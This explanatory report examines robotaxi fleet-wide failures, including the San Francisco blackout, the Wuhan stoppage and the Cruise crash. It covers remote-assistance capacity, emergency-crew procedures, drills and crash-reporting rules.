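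## Preparing for a whole fleet failing at once

Figures such as remote requests per 1,000 miles are averages, and a company that copes well on an average day can still fail badly on an unusual one. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, so if one misreads a junction, the next will probably get it right. But thousands of robotaxis share one driving program, one data network and one help desk, so they are exposed to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which a single problem can stop many of them within minutes.

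In an invented fleet of 800 cars, each car has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If the cars fail independently, ten or more will get stuck in the same hour about once in 8,000 years. If instead no car ever fails alone, but a shared fault stops all 800 once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, the failure rate per car is the same. A city that knows only that rate can't tell whether it needs one tow truck or a hundred.

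### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon. The cars treated the affected junctions as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, and had little trouble for several hours. Occasionally a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power too.

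At about 5 p.m., around sunset, the cars began sending far more questions than usual. Answers slowed down, and cars waited at dark junctions. Some stopped in the middle with their hazard lights on while other drivers swerved round them. One city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes, and a stopped Waymo also held up an ambulance.

Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. Its managers later told the city's elected supervisors that they had wanted riders to finish their trips, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The suspension did not clear the streets quickly. The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. and counted 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco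 Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a figure the company first treated as confidential. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some of the 829 cars stopped more than once.

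The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. It includes cars in ordinary traffic jams, and it counts a car that blocked a junction for an hour the same as one that waited two minutes. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the more basic objection that a car arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

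### The Wuhan stoppage

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's robotaxis began to stop on roads across Wuhan. Police reported more than 100 stopped cars and no injuries. The Chinese site ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives a figure of 80 to 100 and adds that several drivers rear-ended stopped cars.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded. Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, ifeng reported.

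The most likely cause is a broken link between the cars and Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred this from the number of cars that stopped together. ifeng presents it as fact and adds that losing the link triggered a rule to stop on the spot. Neither Baidu nor the government had confirmed any of this by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). If this explanation is right, the cars correctly followed a bad rule. Stopping in lane may be the best option for a car that has lost its sensors, but a car that has lost only its data connection can still detect the road and should be able to pull over.

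More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but probably not much in Wuhan, where they couldn't have reached the cars.

Baidu's Wuhan service closed, and in April three Chinese national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out their own safety reviews. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators also stopped issuing new licences, so Baidu's rivals could not add cars either. The national review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing licences again. By August Baidu's cars were back in a few outer districts of Wuhan. City officials had promised to publish what they found, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Outsiders therefore can't check whether another company's cars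 have the same weakness.

A draft national standard finished in June may prove more useful than the freeze. It requires a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles in early August (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). A proposed road safety law would also set out manufacturers' responsibilities. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, links the proposal to the stoppage.

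### How the queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not published how many questions its cars sent during the blackout, so the numbers here are invented but plausible. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area, each reaches a dark signal every 3 minutes, and one crossing in ten raises a question that takes 30 seconds to answer.

800 ÷ 3 ≈ 267 crossings a minute

267 ÷ 10 ≈ 27 questions a minute

Each assistant can answer two questions a minute, so the operator needs at least 14 assistants. With only 10, it can answer 20 questions a minute, and the backlog at first grows by about 7 a minute.

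The backlog grows more slowly over time because waiting cars reach no new signals. Nearly 60 cars would be waiting after 10 minutes, and nearly 170 after 55 minutes, which is how long Waymo took to suspend its service. The backlog levels off at about 200 cars, when the 600 still moving send 20 questions a minute, as many as the staff can answer. By then, a car with a new question waits about 10 minutes.

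Below the limit, operators get hardly any warning. The same ten assistants could serve 500 cars without a lasting backlog, so an operator watching the first few hours of a blackout might conclude that all was well. Something like this may have happened in San Francisco.

Fourteen assistants would also have little slack, since they would be busy 95% of the time. If questions came at random, about four in five would wait, for 45 seconds on average. With 18 assistants, only about one in six would wait, for about 6 seconds.

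The calculation doesn't account for stopped cars blocking each other. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from December, and pointed out that staff may need to free certain cars first. A help desk that answers questions in the order they arrive could spend its time on cars that other cars are still blocking.

It happened again on 4 July 2026, after fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Crowds and unplanned road closures left Waymos stuck in traffic, some until their batteries ran out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) counts dozens of stranded cars, while *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number at around a dozen. At one junction, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of going round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving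 Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). The human drivers behind them gradually realised the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one at a time.

### What each protection costs

Cutting the number of questions helps most. If one crossing in 100 raised a question, the 800 cars would send fewer than three questions a minute, and two assistants could keep up. But the cars would then decide alone in cases where a person might have held them back. The fleet would send 1,600 questions an hour at the original rate. If assistants prevent one dangerous crossing per 1,000 answers, dropping the check would let through one or two dangerous crossings an hour. An operator should measure how often assistants prevent a dangerous crossing before it changes the rule.

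Reserve staff would let a company keep the human check, but they have to start within minutes. The company could train office employees to answer a single type of question, such as whether a dark junction is clear, and have them practise every month. It would pay for many hours of training that it seldom uses. The reserve should also work outside the city the cars serve. After an earthquake in San Francisco, Waymo's assistants in the Philippines would still have electricity and would not be looking for their own families. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood criticised Waymo for relying on these assistants during an emergency, and they could not help if the connection to the city failed.

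Taking cars off the road works if the operator acts before the backlog forms. In the example, withdrawing a little over 200 cars would let ten assistants keep up. The operator could start with empty cars, so that no passengers are stranded. The cars should park nearby, because returning to the depot would take them through more dark signals. Parking all 800 would take nearly 5 km of kerb, and a city could agree the places in advance. False alarms cost the company fares and leave people without rides.

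Regulators could use the same arithmetic to limit fleet size. One assistant can support 60 cars in the example, so a permit could allow 60 cars for every assistant the company has shown it can make available at short notice. Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the Bay Area by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). If a blackout affected them all, they would need 20 assistants with no other work. Like a freeway ban, a cap has a safety downside, because it sends some riders back to human drivers.

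None of this protects against a bad software update, but a company can limit the damage by sending each release to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose 40 cars drive 6,000 miles a day between them, and a new fault appears on average once every 10,000 miles. Three days of driving would have an 83% chance of revealing it. If the release fixes a dangerous fault, though, the delay leaves that fault in the rest of the fleet for longer. The trial will also miss a fault that appears only in a blackout, unless a blackout happens during the trial.

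Backup communications can include a second mobile network or a satellite link. Smith wondered whether Waymo had either. Two mobile networks may depend on the same power supply or cable, so the company has to check that they can't fail together. Even then, a car needs a way to get off the road safely without any connection.

Retrieval crews are a slow last resort. If one crew needs half an hour for each car, ten crews would take more than three hours to collect 63 cars. Traffic after an earthquake would delay them too, so it would help to station them in several districts. A crew member can cycle to a Waymo and drive it away by hand. Nobody can drive a Cybercab by hand, so Tesla should have to show how its crews would move one that has lost power. California will require local technicians from July 2028. The same law requires companies to tell cities where their cars are during a widespread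 failure.

### A drill the operator could fail

After the blackout, Koopman told Reuters that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake, the Cyprus Mail reported. San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and to make companies test those plans with the city, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road.

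The tabletop exercise costs little and mainly shows who has the authority to decide. The organiser might announce a large earthquake at 5 p.m. on a weekday, with half the traffic signals dark, one mobile network down and gas fires near two main roads. The company has to name the person who would stop the service and say how long that would take. For a flood, the organiser can make the water rise faster than forecast. For an evacuation, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the robotaxis leave the roads or carry people out. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley want planners to consider what happens when many people depend on the cars. A fleet that withdraws for safety could strand people who don't own cars.

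The road exercise needs perhaps 50 empty cars and a closed district early on a Sunday. City engineers switch off the traffic signals, and the company cuts the data link without telling its operations staff when. Fifty cars can't overload a help desk, so the organisers also send it simulated questions at the rate a full fleet would. Observers on the street record where each car stops, because the company's own logs may not show that a car is in the way.

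The pass marks below are examples. A city would set its own, and it should do so before the drill.

| Event in the drill | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| All signals in the district go dark | No car blocks a lane for more than two minutes while it waits for an answer |
| The data link fails | Every car leaves junctions, tram tracks and fast lanes without help |
| Half the remote staff are unavailable | The company starts withdrawing cars before 20 are waiting |
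| The city declares an evacuation route | No robotaxi remains on the route after ten minutes |
| A road floods behind the cars | Every car finds another way out or parks on higher ground |
| Five cars lose power | Crews move all five within 30 minutes |

Even if all 50 cars clear the road, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 48 blocked lanes in a fleet of 800. Six clean runs would lower that limit to 1%. The rule holds only if cars fail independently, so the runs should differ in weather, district and type of failure. Six identical runs would provide little evidence about other conditions.

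### What Waymo has changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region get that information directly, so "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told the supervisors in March (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also described a triage system for urgent problems, but would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

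The change deals with the right problem, since most of the questions in December were probably unnecessary. But it also creates a new way for the fleet to fail together, because one wrong message could now mislead every car in a district. In a blackout, police often direct traffic by hand at dark junctions. For much of 2026, Waymo was telling its cars to cross these junctions more decisively even though it had not yet fixed the hand-signal fault behind its November recall.

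No outside body appears to have published a test of the new system. Waymo's cars jammed again on the Fourth of July, though this time the signals were working and the roads were full. San Francisco's transportation authority plans to use a federal grant to develop joint emergency procedures with companies and neighbouring agencies, but it has not announced a drill.

The state has not required a disaster plan either. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address, and the city disagreed. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, lists issues including airport pickups and the reinstatement of suspended permits, but not disaster plans. The commission adopted the decision unanimously on 3 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi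 airport pickups in California* (2026). The draft left the wider proceeding open, so the commission could still take up the city's request.

Meanwhile, the city could ask Waymo for a test that needs no closed roads. Waymo could run its current software on its recordings from 20 December, with and without the blackout message, and report how many questions the cars would send each minute after 5 p.m. A city official should choose the junctions and include some where an officer was directing traffic.

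## Preparing police, fire and ambulance crews

During San Francisco's December blackout, police officers had to move some of the stalled Waymos themselves. Crews also encounter driverless taxis on ordinary days, often when they have no time to spare.

In March 2026, a frozen Waymo blocked the path of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The ambulance driver reversed out and took another route, Futurism reports. The driver was probably right not to wait, because calling the company could easily have taken longer than the detour. A working procedure should start with the same rule, that crews go round the car if they can and let the dispatcher report the obstruction.

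### Identifying the car and reaching a person

If the crew has to deal with the car, it must first find out which company runs it. In February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's web page *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 response plans from 16 companies, including truck operators. The City of Austin lists six operators on its streets, though only Waymo and Tesla are past the testing stage.

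Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants one standard approach for all driverless taxis. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* that no firefighter on a four-minute response will look up the model and the company. In 2024 the police in Culver City, California, kept Waymo's guidebook in the watch commander's office, according to the department's bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace*. A card in every emergency vehicle, with a photograph of each taxi model and its hotline number, would be more useful at the roadside.

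The dispatcher can call the company while the crew is still on its way. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) allows for this at several points. Motional is an exception because its staff ride in the front seat or follow in another car, according to its Nevada plan (2026).

Hotlines can fail when crews need them most. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified at a hearing on the blackout that one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo.

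The table compares three cars, using Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) and Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025).

| Task | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to staff from the car | Press a disengage button on the steering wheel | Touch the support icon on a screen | Use the speaker on the outside of the doors |
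| Keep it from driving off | Open a door and leave it open | Block it on all sides, then open a door or unbuckle a passenger's belt | Ask Zoox, whose staff alone can switch off the automation |
| Check that the automation is off | Try to change gear | Look for rapidly flashing hazard lights | Look for end-panel lights that are unlit, orange or purple, not green |
| Move it | Drive it once Waymo authorises manual mode | Ask Tesla to move it, or to let an officer drive it | Tow it if it cannot move itself |
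| Open it without the company's help | Break a window | Break a front window and lift the release inside | Press the door button, or break the glass and pull the emergency handle |

### Stopping it and moving it

A stationary electric car may start moving silently. Hazard lights are an unreliable sign of whether it will move, because they mean different things on different cars. A Waymo flashes them whenever it has pulled over or stopped for a long time, so they don't show that the automation is off. Tesla tells crews that rapid flashing, at about twice the normal rate, means the automation is off. But under its plan, the car also flashes rapidly while it is still pulling over because of a connection or hardware fault. Crews should keep clear of the car's path until it has stopped, then chock the wheels whatever the lights are doing.

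If nobody answers and the car is endangering someone, TxDOT advises officers to box it in with their own vehicles or, if they can't, to bump it, because a Level 4 car should stop after a collision. TxDOT also warns that some cars may still try to pull over after a crash, as Cruise's car did in 2023, so bumping is a last resort and nobody should be standing near the car.

Emergency crews usually need the company's permission to move the car. Waymo may ask for proof of identity before it authorises manual mode. Tesla requires officers or firefighters to be in uniform and show identification to a camera between the front and rear doors. A firefighter in breathing apparatus may not have a badge within reach, so the city and the company could agree in advance to accept a call from the dispatch centre's own line as proof of identity.

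Pushing the car is riskier with some models than with others. Zoox lets crews use a push bumper when its own team is not there, though this could damage the sensors. Tesla warns that pushing its car without first putting it into neutral or tow mode can overheat the motor.

Carroll told San Francisco's supervisors that officers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. A Waymo spokesperson replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its vehicles, and that the company did not want them to do this by default. At the hearing, Waymo also said it had trained about 1,000 local responders through its online programme. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that the company still seemed to expect crews to do the work and was only offering to train them better.

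Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person at over 150 agencies, and it has created an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association. But moving a stuck car still takes a trained officer away from her own job, so a city should also ask how quickly the company's roadside staff arrive.

### Opening it and treating a passenger

Under TxDOT's procedure for an unresponsive passenger, the crew pulls up behind the car, blocks it, and asks the company to switch off the automation and unlock the doors. If the crew can't reach the company in an emergency, they break a window and use the mechanical release.

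Crews need to practise finding the manual door release. On the Tesla, the rear release is a cable behind a cover at the bottom of the door pocket. Zoox's powered doors keep working for only about five minutes after a crash. If the Zoox's door button turns red, the doors can't open from that side, and the crew should try the other side before breaking the glass.

If the battery is smoking, the crew should not wait for the company to unlock a door. Cutting the power does not make the battery itself safe. Tesla tells crews to cut a marked cable loop in two places, so that the ends cannot touch again, and to treat the high-voltage parts as live even then. Zoox warns that a battery fire may need up to 40,000 gallons of water, so the dispatcher should arrange a water supply early.

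### Passengers who are asleep

Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a conventional taxi, the driver would shake the passenger awake. A remote assistant can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin camera, and company rules often require a 911 call if the passenger does not respond. One Los Angeles rider woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended.

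If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, though San Francisco has not released its own figure. Waymo says it has trained staff to support riders. David Margines, one of its product directors, argues that its cars can be safer in a medical emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond.

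Companies could reduce these calls by sending their own staff to passengers who are clearly breathing. But at Austin's rate of about 132 calls a year, around four passengers a year need to go to hospital. If remote staff wrongly judged one in ten of those four to be just asleep, they would miss a patient every two and a half years. Sending a single paramedic first would save most of the crew time without relying entirely on a camera.

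### What the calls cost, and who should pay

For a rough estimate of the yearly cost to a city like Austin, suppose each sleeper call occupies a fire engine and an ambulance, with six crew in total, for 40 minutes. Suppose too that each crew member costs $100 an hour, including a share of the vehicle's cost.

132 × 6 × ⅔ × $100 = $52,800

If two police officers also spend half an hour on each of 100 stuck cars, at the same hourly cost, that adds $10,000 and brings the total to about $63,000. Waymo had about 300 cars in Austin in spring 2026, according to Texas Standard. At the national average of about 19 rides per car per day, based on February's figures, the cost is about 3 cents a ride. Doubling both the hourly cost and the time per call would raise it to 12 cents.

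The operator could easily pay that, but paying would not solve the larger problem, which is that one engine and one ambulance are unavailable to anyone else for 88 hours a year.

Smith, who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams, argues that cities are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that companies have less reason to fix problems when somebody else deals with them. But the public does not usually expect a taxi firm to pay when a passenger falls ill, and the cars may also reduce the number of crashes that crews have to attend. A fee for every 911 call could also make a remote assistant hesitate to call for the few passengers who need hospital care.

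It would be better to charge operators each time public crews move a stuck car, because that gives the companies a reason to send their own staff. A flat fee per vehicle would be better for medical calls because it does not discourage anyone from calling an ambulance. A bill in Washington, DC, would tax driverless miles, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that the money would go to a labour support fund and the transit authority.

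### Closing an area to the fleet

At a large fire, the crew needs to deal with the robotaxi in front of it and keep others away. Tesla will block its service within 1,000 feet of a location for about an hour, or longer on request. The caller has to give the latitude and longitude, which a dispatcher can supply more easily than a firefighter. Tesla's plan gives different phone numbers for this request in different places, so the city should ask which one to use. Waymo's 2025 guide for Texas has no procedure for closing an area.

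California's rules of April 2026 require a company to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official's order, to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area. At 25 mph, a car covers about 4,400 feet in two minutes, so a car well outside the area when the official gives the order could still reach a fire before the company redirects it. In the first few minutes, crews depend on the software to recognise the scene by itself.

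### What Texas requires

Texas has required commercial operators to hold a state authorisation since 28 May 2026. Applicants must file a response plan with the Department of Public Safety and fit their cars with recording devices, among other conditions. Police can look up a car's authorisation online, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026). This improves on 2025, when Austin could not require Tesla to share its information for emergency crews before launch (Fortune, 2025).

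The sheet does not set a time limit for answering crews or a duty to clear an area. The department can act against an operator only if a car is driving in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A car that blocks an ambulance might meet that test, but one that takes up half an hour of a police officer's time probably would not. State law also prevents cities from making stricter rules. An Austin fire official, McElearney, wants crews to have more authority to take control of the vehicles, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026).

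### The federal letter

On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency", the kind of design shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concludes that Waymo was his real target.

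The letter demanded meetings by the end of the month but created no new legal duty. On 30 July NHTSA announced work on a national performance standard and opened a public docket on subjects including how the cars deal with emergency crews. A bill introduced in Congress that summer would require hotlines, area closures and enforceable performance standards, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). *Mid-Summer News* notes that Zoox also recalled its software that summer because a car could drive into heavy smoke at a fire. Waymo's recall over police hand signals followed in November.

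Incidents continued on 14 September, when an empty Waymo got in the way of an Austin fire engine turning into a hotel driveway (AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026)). On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol rolling roadblock, and the agency later said it had not communicated with the company about the incident (Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*).

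On 20 November a Waymo car moved into a taped-off crash scene in Phoenix where two people had been seriously hurt. Waymo told FOX 10 Phoenix (*Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*) that the tape had fallen and the car inched forward, then stopped when an officer signalled. The officer called Waymo, and the car backed out. Calling the company worked, but it took her away from the crash.

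These cases don't show whether the problem is growing, because fleets are expanding and nobody publishes a full count. A UC Berkeley researcher was still collecting crews' experiences in November, according to Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS*. TxDOT suggests that cities track these encounters and use the record in their talks with operators.

### What a fire chief should see before launch

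The chief should ask for a night demonstration with the company's cars and her own crews. The 30-second limit is California's, and the other time limits here are examples.

1. A crew that has not rehearsed identifies the model and reaches a person within a minute.
2. The company answers the dispatcher within 30 seconds while 30 other callers are on the line.
3. A fire engine approaches from behind, from ahead and from a side street, and the car clears its path each time, including when it is boxed in at a red light.
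4. The car stays out of a scene marked with smoke, flares, hoses and fallen tape.
5. A firefighter in full gear, with no badge to hand, gets a stopped car moved within two minutes.
6. With the data link cut, a crew immobilises the car, opens it and lifts a dummy from the back seat.
7. Remote staff correctly judge whether an actor slumped in the back is breathing.
8. The dispatcher closes an area, and observers on the street time how long the last car takes to leave.
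9. A local tow operator removes a car that has no power.

The company should repeat the demonstration for each new model. Waymo already has a separate guide for its newer Ojai, and crews trained on Tesla's Model Y will find no steering wheel in a Cybercab.

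## Investigating failures and deciding who answers for them

US reporting rules cover crashes, so a company does not have to tell the federal government when its driverless taxi blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. Regulators may hear about such failures only from a fire chief's complaint or an online video.

### What American companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets crash-reporting rules for named manufacturers and operators. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, even if only from an unverified news report.

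| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days |
| Damage of more than $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if another vehicle hit the robotaxi | No report |
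| Entering a closed road or blocking an ambulance, with no crash | No report |

A robotaxi can count as involved in a crash between other people if its driving contributed to the crash, even if it didn't touch anyone. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

These rules took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and ten days to update the report. They also had to report every crash, however slight. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. These are fair reasons for a longer deadline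 in routine cases, but direct contact is voluntary, and the rest of a fleet may keep driving with the same fault during the extra four days. A city can ask for an immediate phone call in its own agreement with the operator.

Companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the account should rarely, if ever, be secret. The organisation also objects that companies need not report crashes they haven't heard about. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post. Robotaxi operators are less likely to miss a crash because they monitor their cars closely.

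NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. The order is meant to alert the agency to individual crashes that may reveal a defect, which does not require a crash rate. It runs until April 2028. NHTSA announced in 2025 that it would propose a permanent version, according to Mondaq. That version could require the mileage figures that IIHS wants.

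### Reporting in Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, leaves much of the detail to regulations. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and a more serious crime if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also nominate a person to answer for the information it provides. Ministers can also require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, which would reveal failures that the company missed or chose not to report.

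China's 2021 national rules for road tests and pilot services set tighter reporting deadlines. A company has 24 hours to report a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. Once the police assign responsibility, the company has five working days to explain the cause. The car must keep its data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or system failure. But the 24-hour deadline also depends on serious harm, so the national rules alone might not have required such a report of the Wuhan stoppage, in which nobody was hurt. Cities can add their own requirements.

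### Warning signs to add

A regulator could require monthly reports of a few events that often precede serious harm:

- entering a road, lane or emergency scene that the authorities have closed
- blocking or delaying an emergency vehicle
- passing a stopped school bus or disobeying a police officer's signal
- stopping in a traffic lane for more than two minutes
- moving again after hitting a person, before anyone has checked where she is
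- losing contact with ten or more cars at once

The last two should be reported by phone within the hour. Each monthly report should include the software version and the miles driven in each district, because the counts will be hard to interpret without them.

Regulators have required some of this before. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by postcode area, its main software changes and its known traffic violations. German law requires driverless cars to store data on crashes, near-crashes and remote interventions.

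A company that looks hard for its own failures will report more of them than one that doesn't. The regulator should therefore compare each company's reports with police and fire department logs, and worry more about events that appear only in those logs than about a high number of reports.

### Who investigates

Several bodies may examine the same crash, but they want to know different things.

| Body | Main question | Powers |
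|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Does the vehicle or its software have a safety defect? | Demand information, order a recall, seek penalties |
| NTSB | What caused the crash, and what would prevent another? | Investigate and recommend, but not order changes |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Is it safe for the company to keep driving here? | Restrict or suspend its driving permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Should the company carry passengers? | Impose penalties, suspend its passenger permit |
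| The company | What happened, and should the fleet stop now? | Stop every car within minutes |

The NTSB is independent of the agency that writes the vehicle rules, so it can criticise those rules as well as the company. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps the board be frank about causes. Britain's Act similarly provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

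All the outside bodies depend on the company at first because it has the video and software records. In the Cruise case, that dependence caused almost as much trouble as the crash.

### The Cruise crash

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account, a review that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash itself.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal paused in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

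The software had tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her, but it didn't predict that she would land in the driverless car's path. The car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph and had barely begun to brake when it reached her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. The timings make that conclusion debatable. At those speeds the car covered about 77 feet in 2.9 seconds, and it could have stopped in about 16 feet once it was braking hard on a dry road. It would have stopped short of her even if it had started braking two seconds after the Nissan's impact. But a driver would have had to brake for a crash in the next lane before knowing where the woman would fall.

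The next mistake is harder to excuse. Just before impact, the car's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, but to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a person. It therefore stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with her underneath.

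The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software was programmed to drive as much as 100 feet, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the review. The car stopped early only because one wheel was spinning against her leg, which the software classified as a faulty sensor.

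A camera on the left side had her legs in view the whole time. Exponent found no broken part that contributed to the crash and concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before moving.

### What managers told the regulators

The car came to rest about nine seconds after hitting her, but Cruise's managers had much longer to think. The table lists the main events of the following day, with times from Luu's notes.

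| 3 October 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement that blames the Nissan. Staff later say they did not yet know about the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video is ready, but nobody gets an alert for four hours |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders decide not to correct the statement or give journalists the full video |
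| 10:30 a.m. | Staff play the video to NHTSA. It freezes, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | The same thing happens with the DMV |
| 12:40 p.m. | Safety and engineering staff ask whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive and chief operating officer refuse |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise's written report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies see the full video and ask about the dragging |

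More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, and it appeared as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. But the plan was to play the video without commentary and wait for questions. The regulators could not ask about the dragging because they hadn't seen it.

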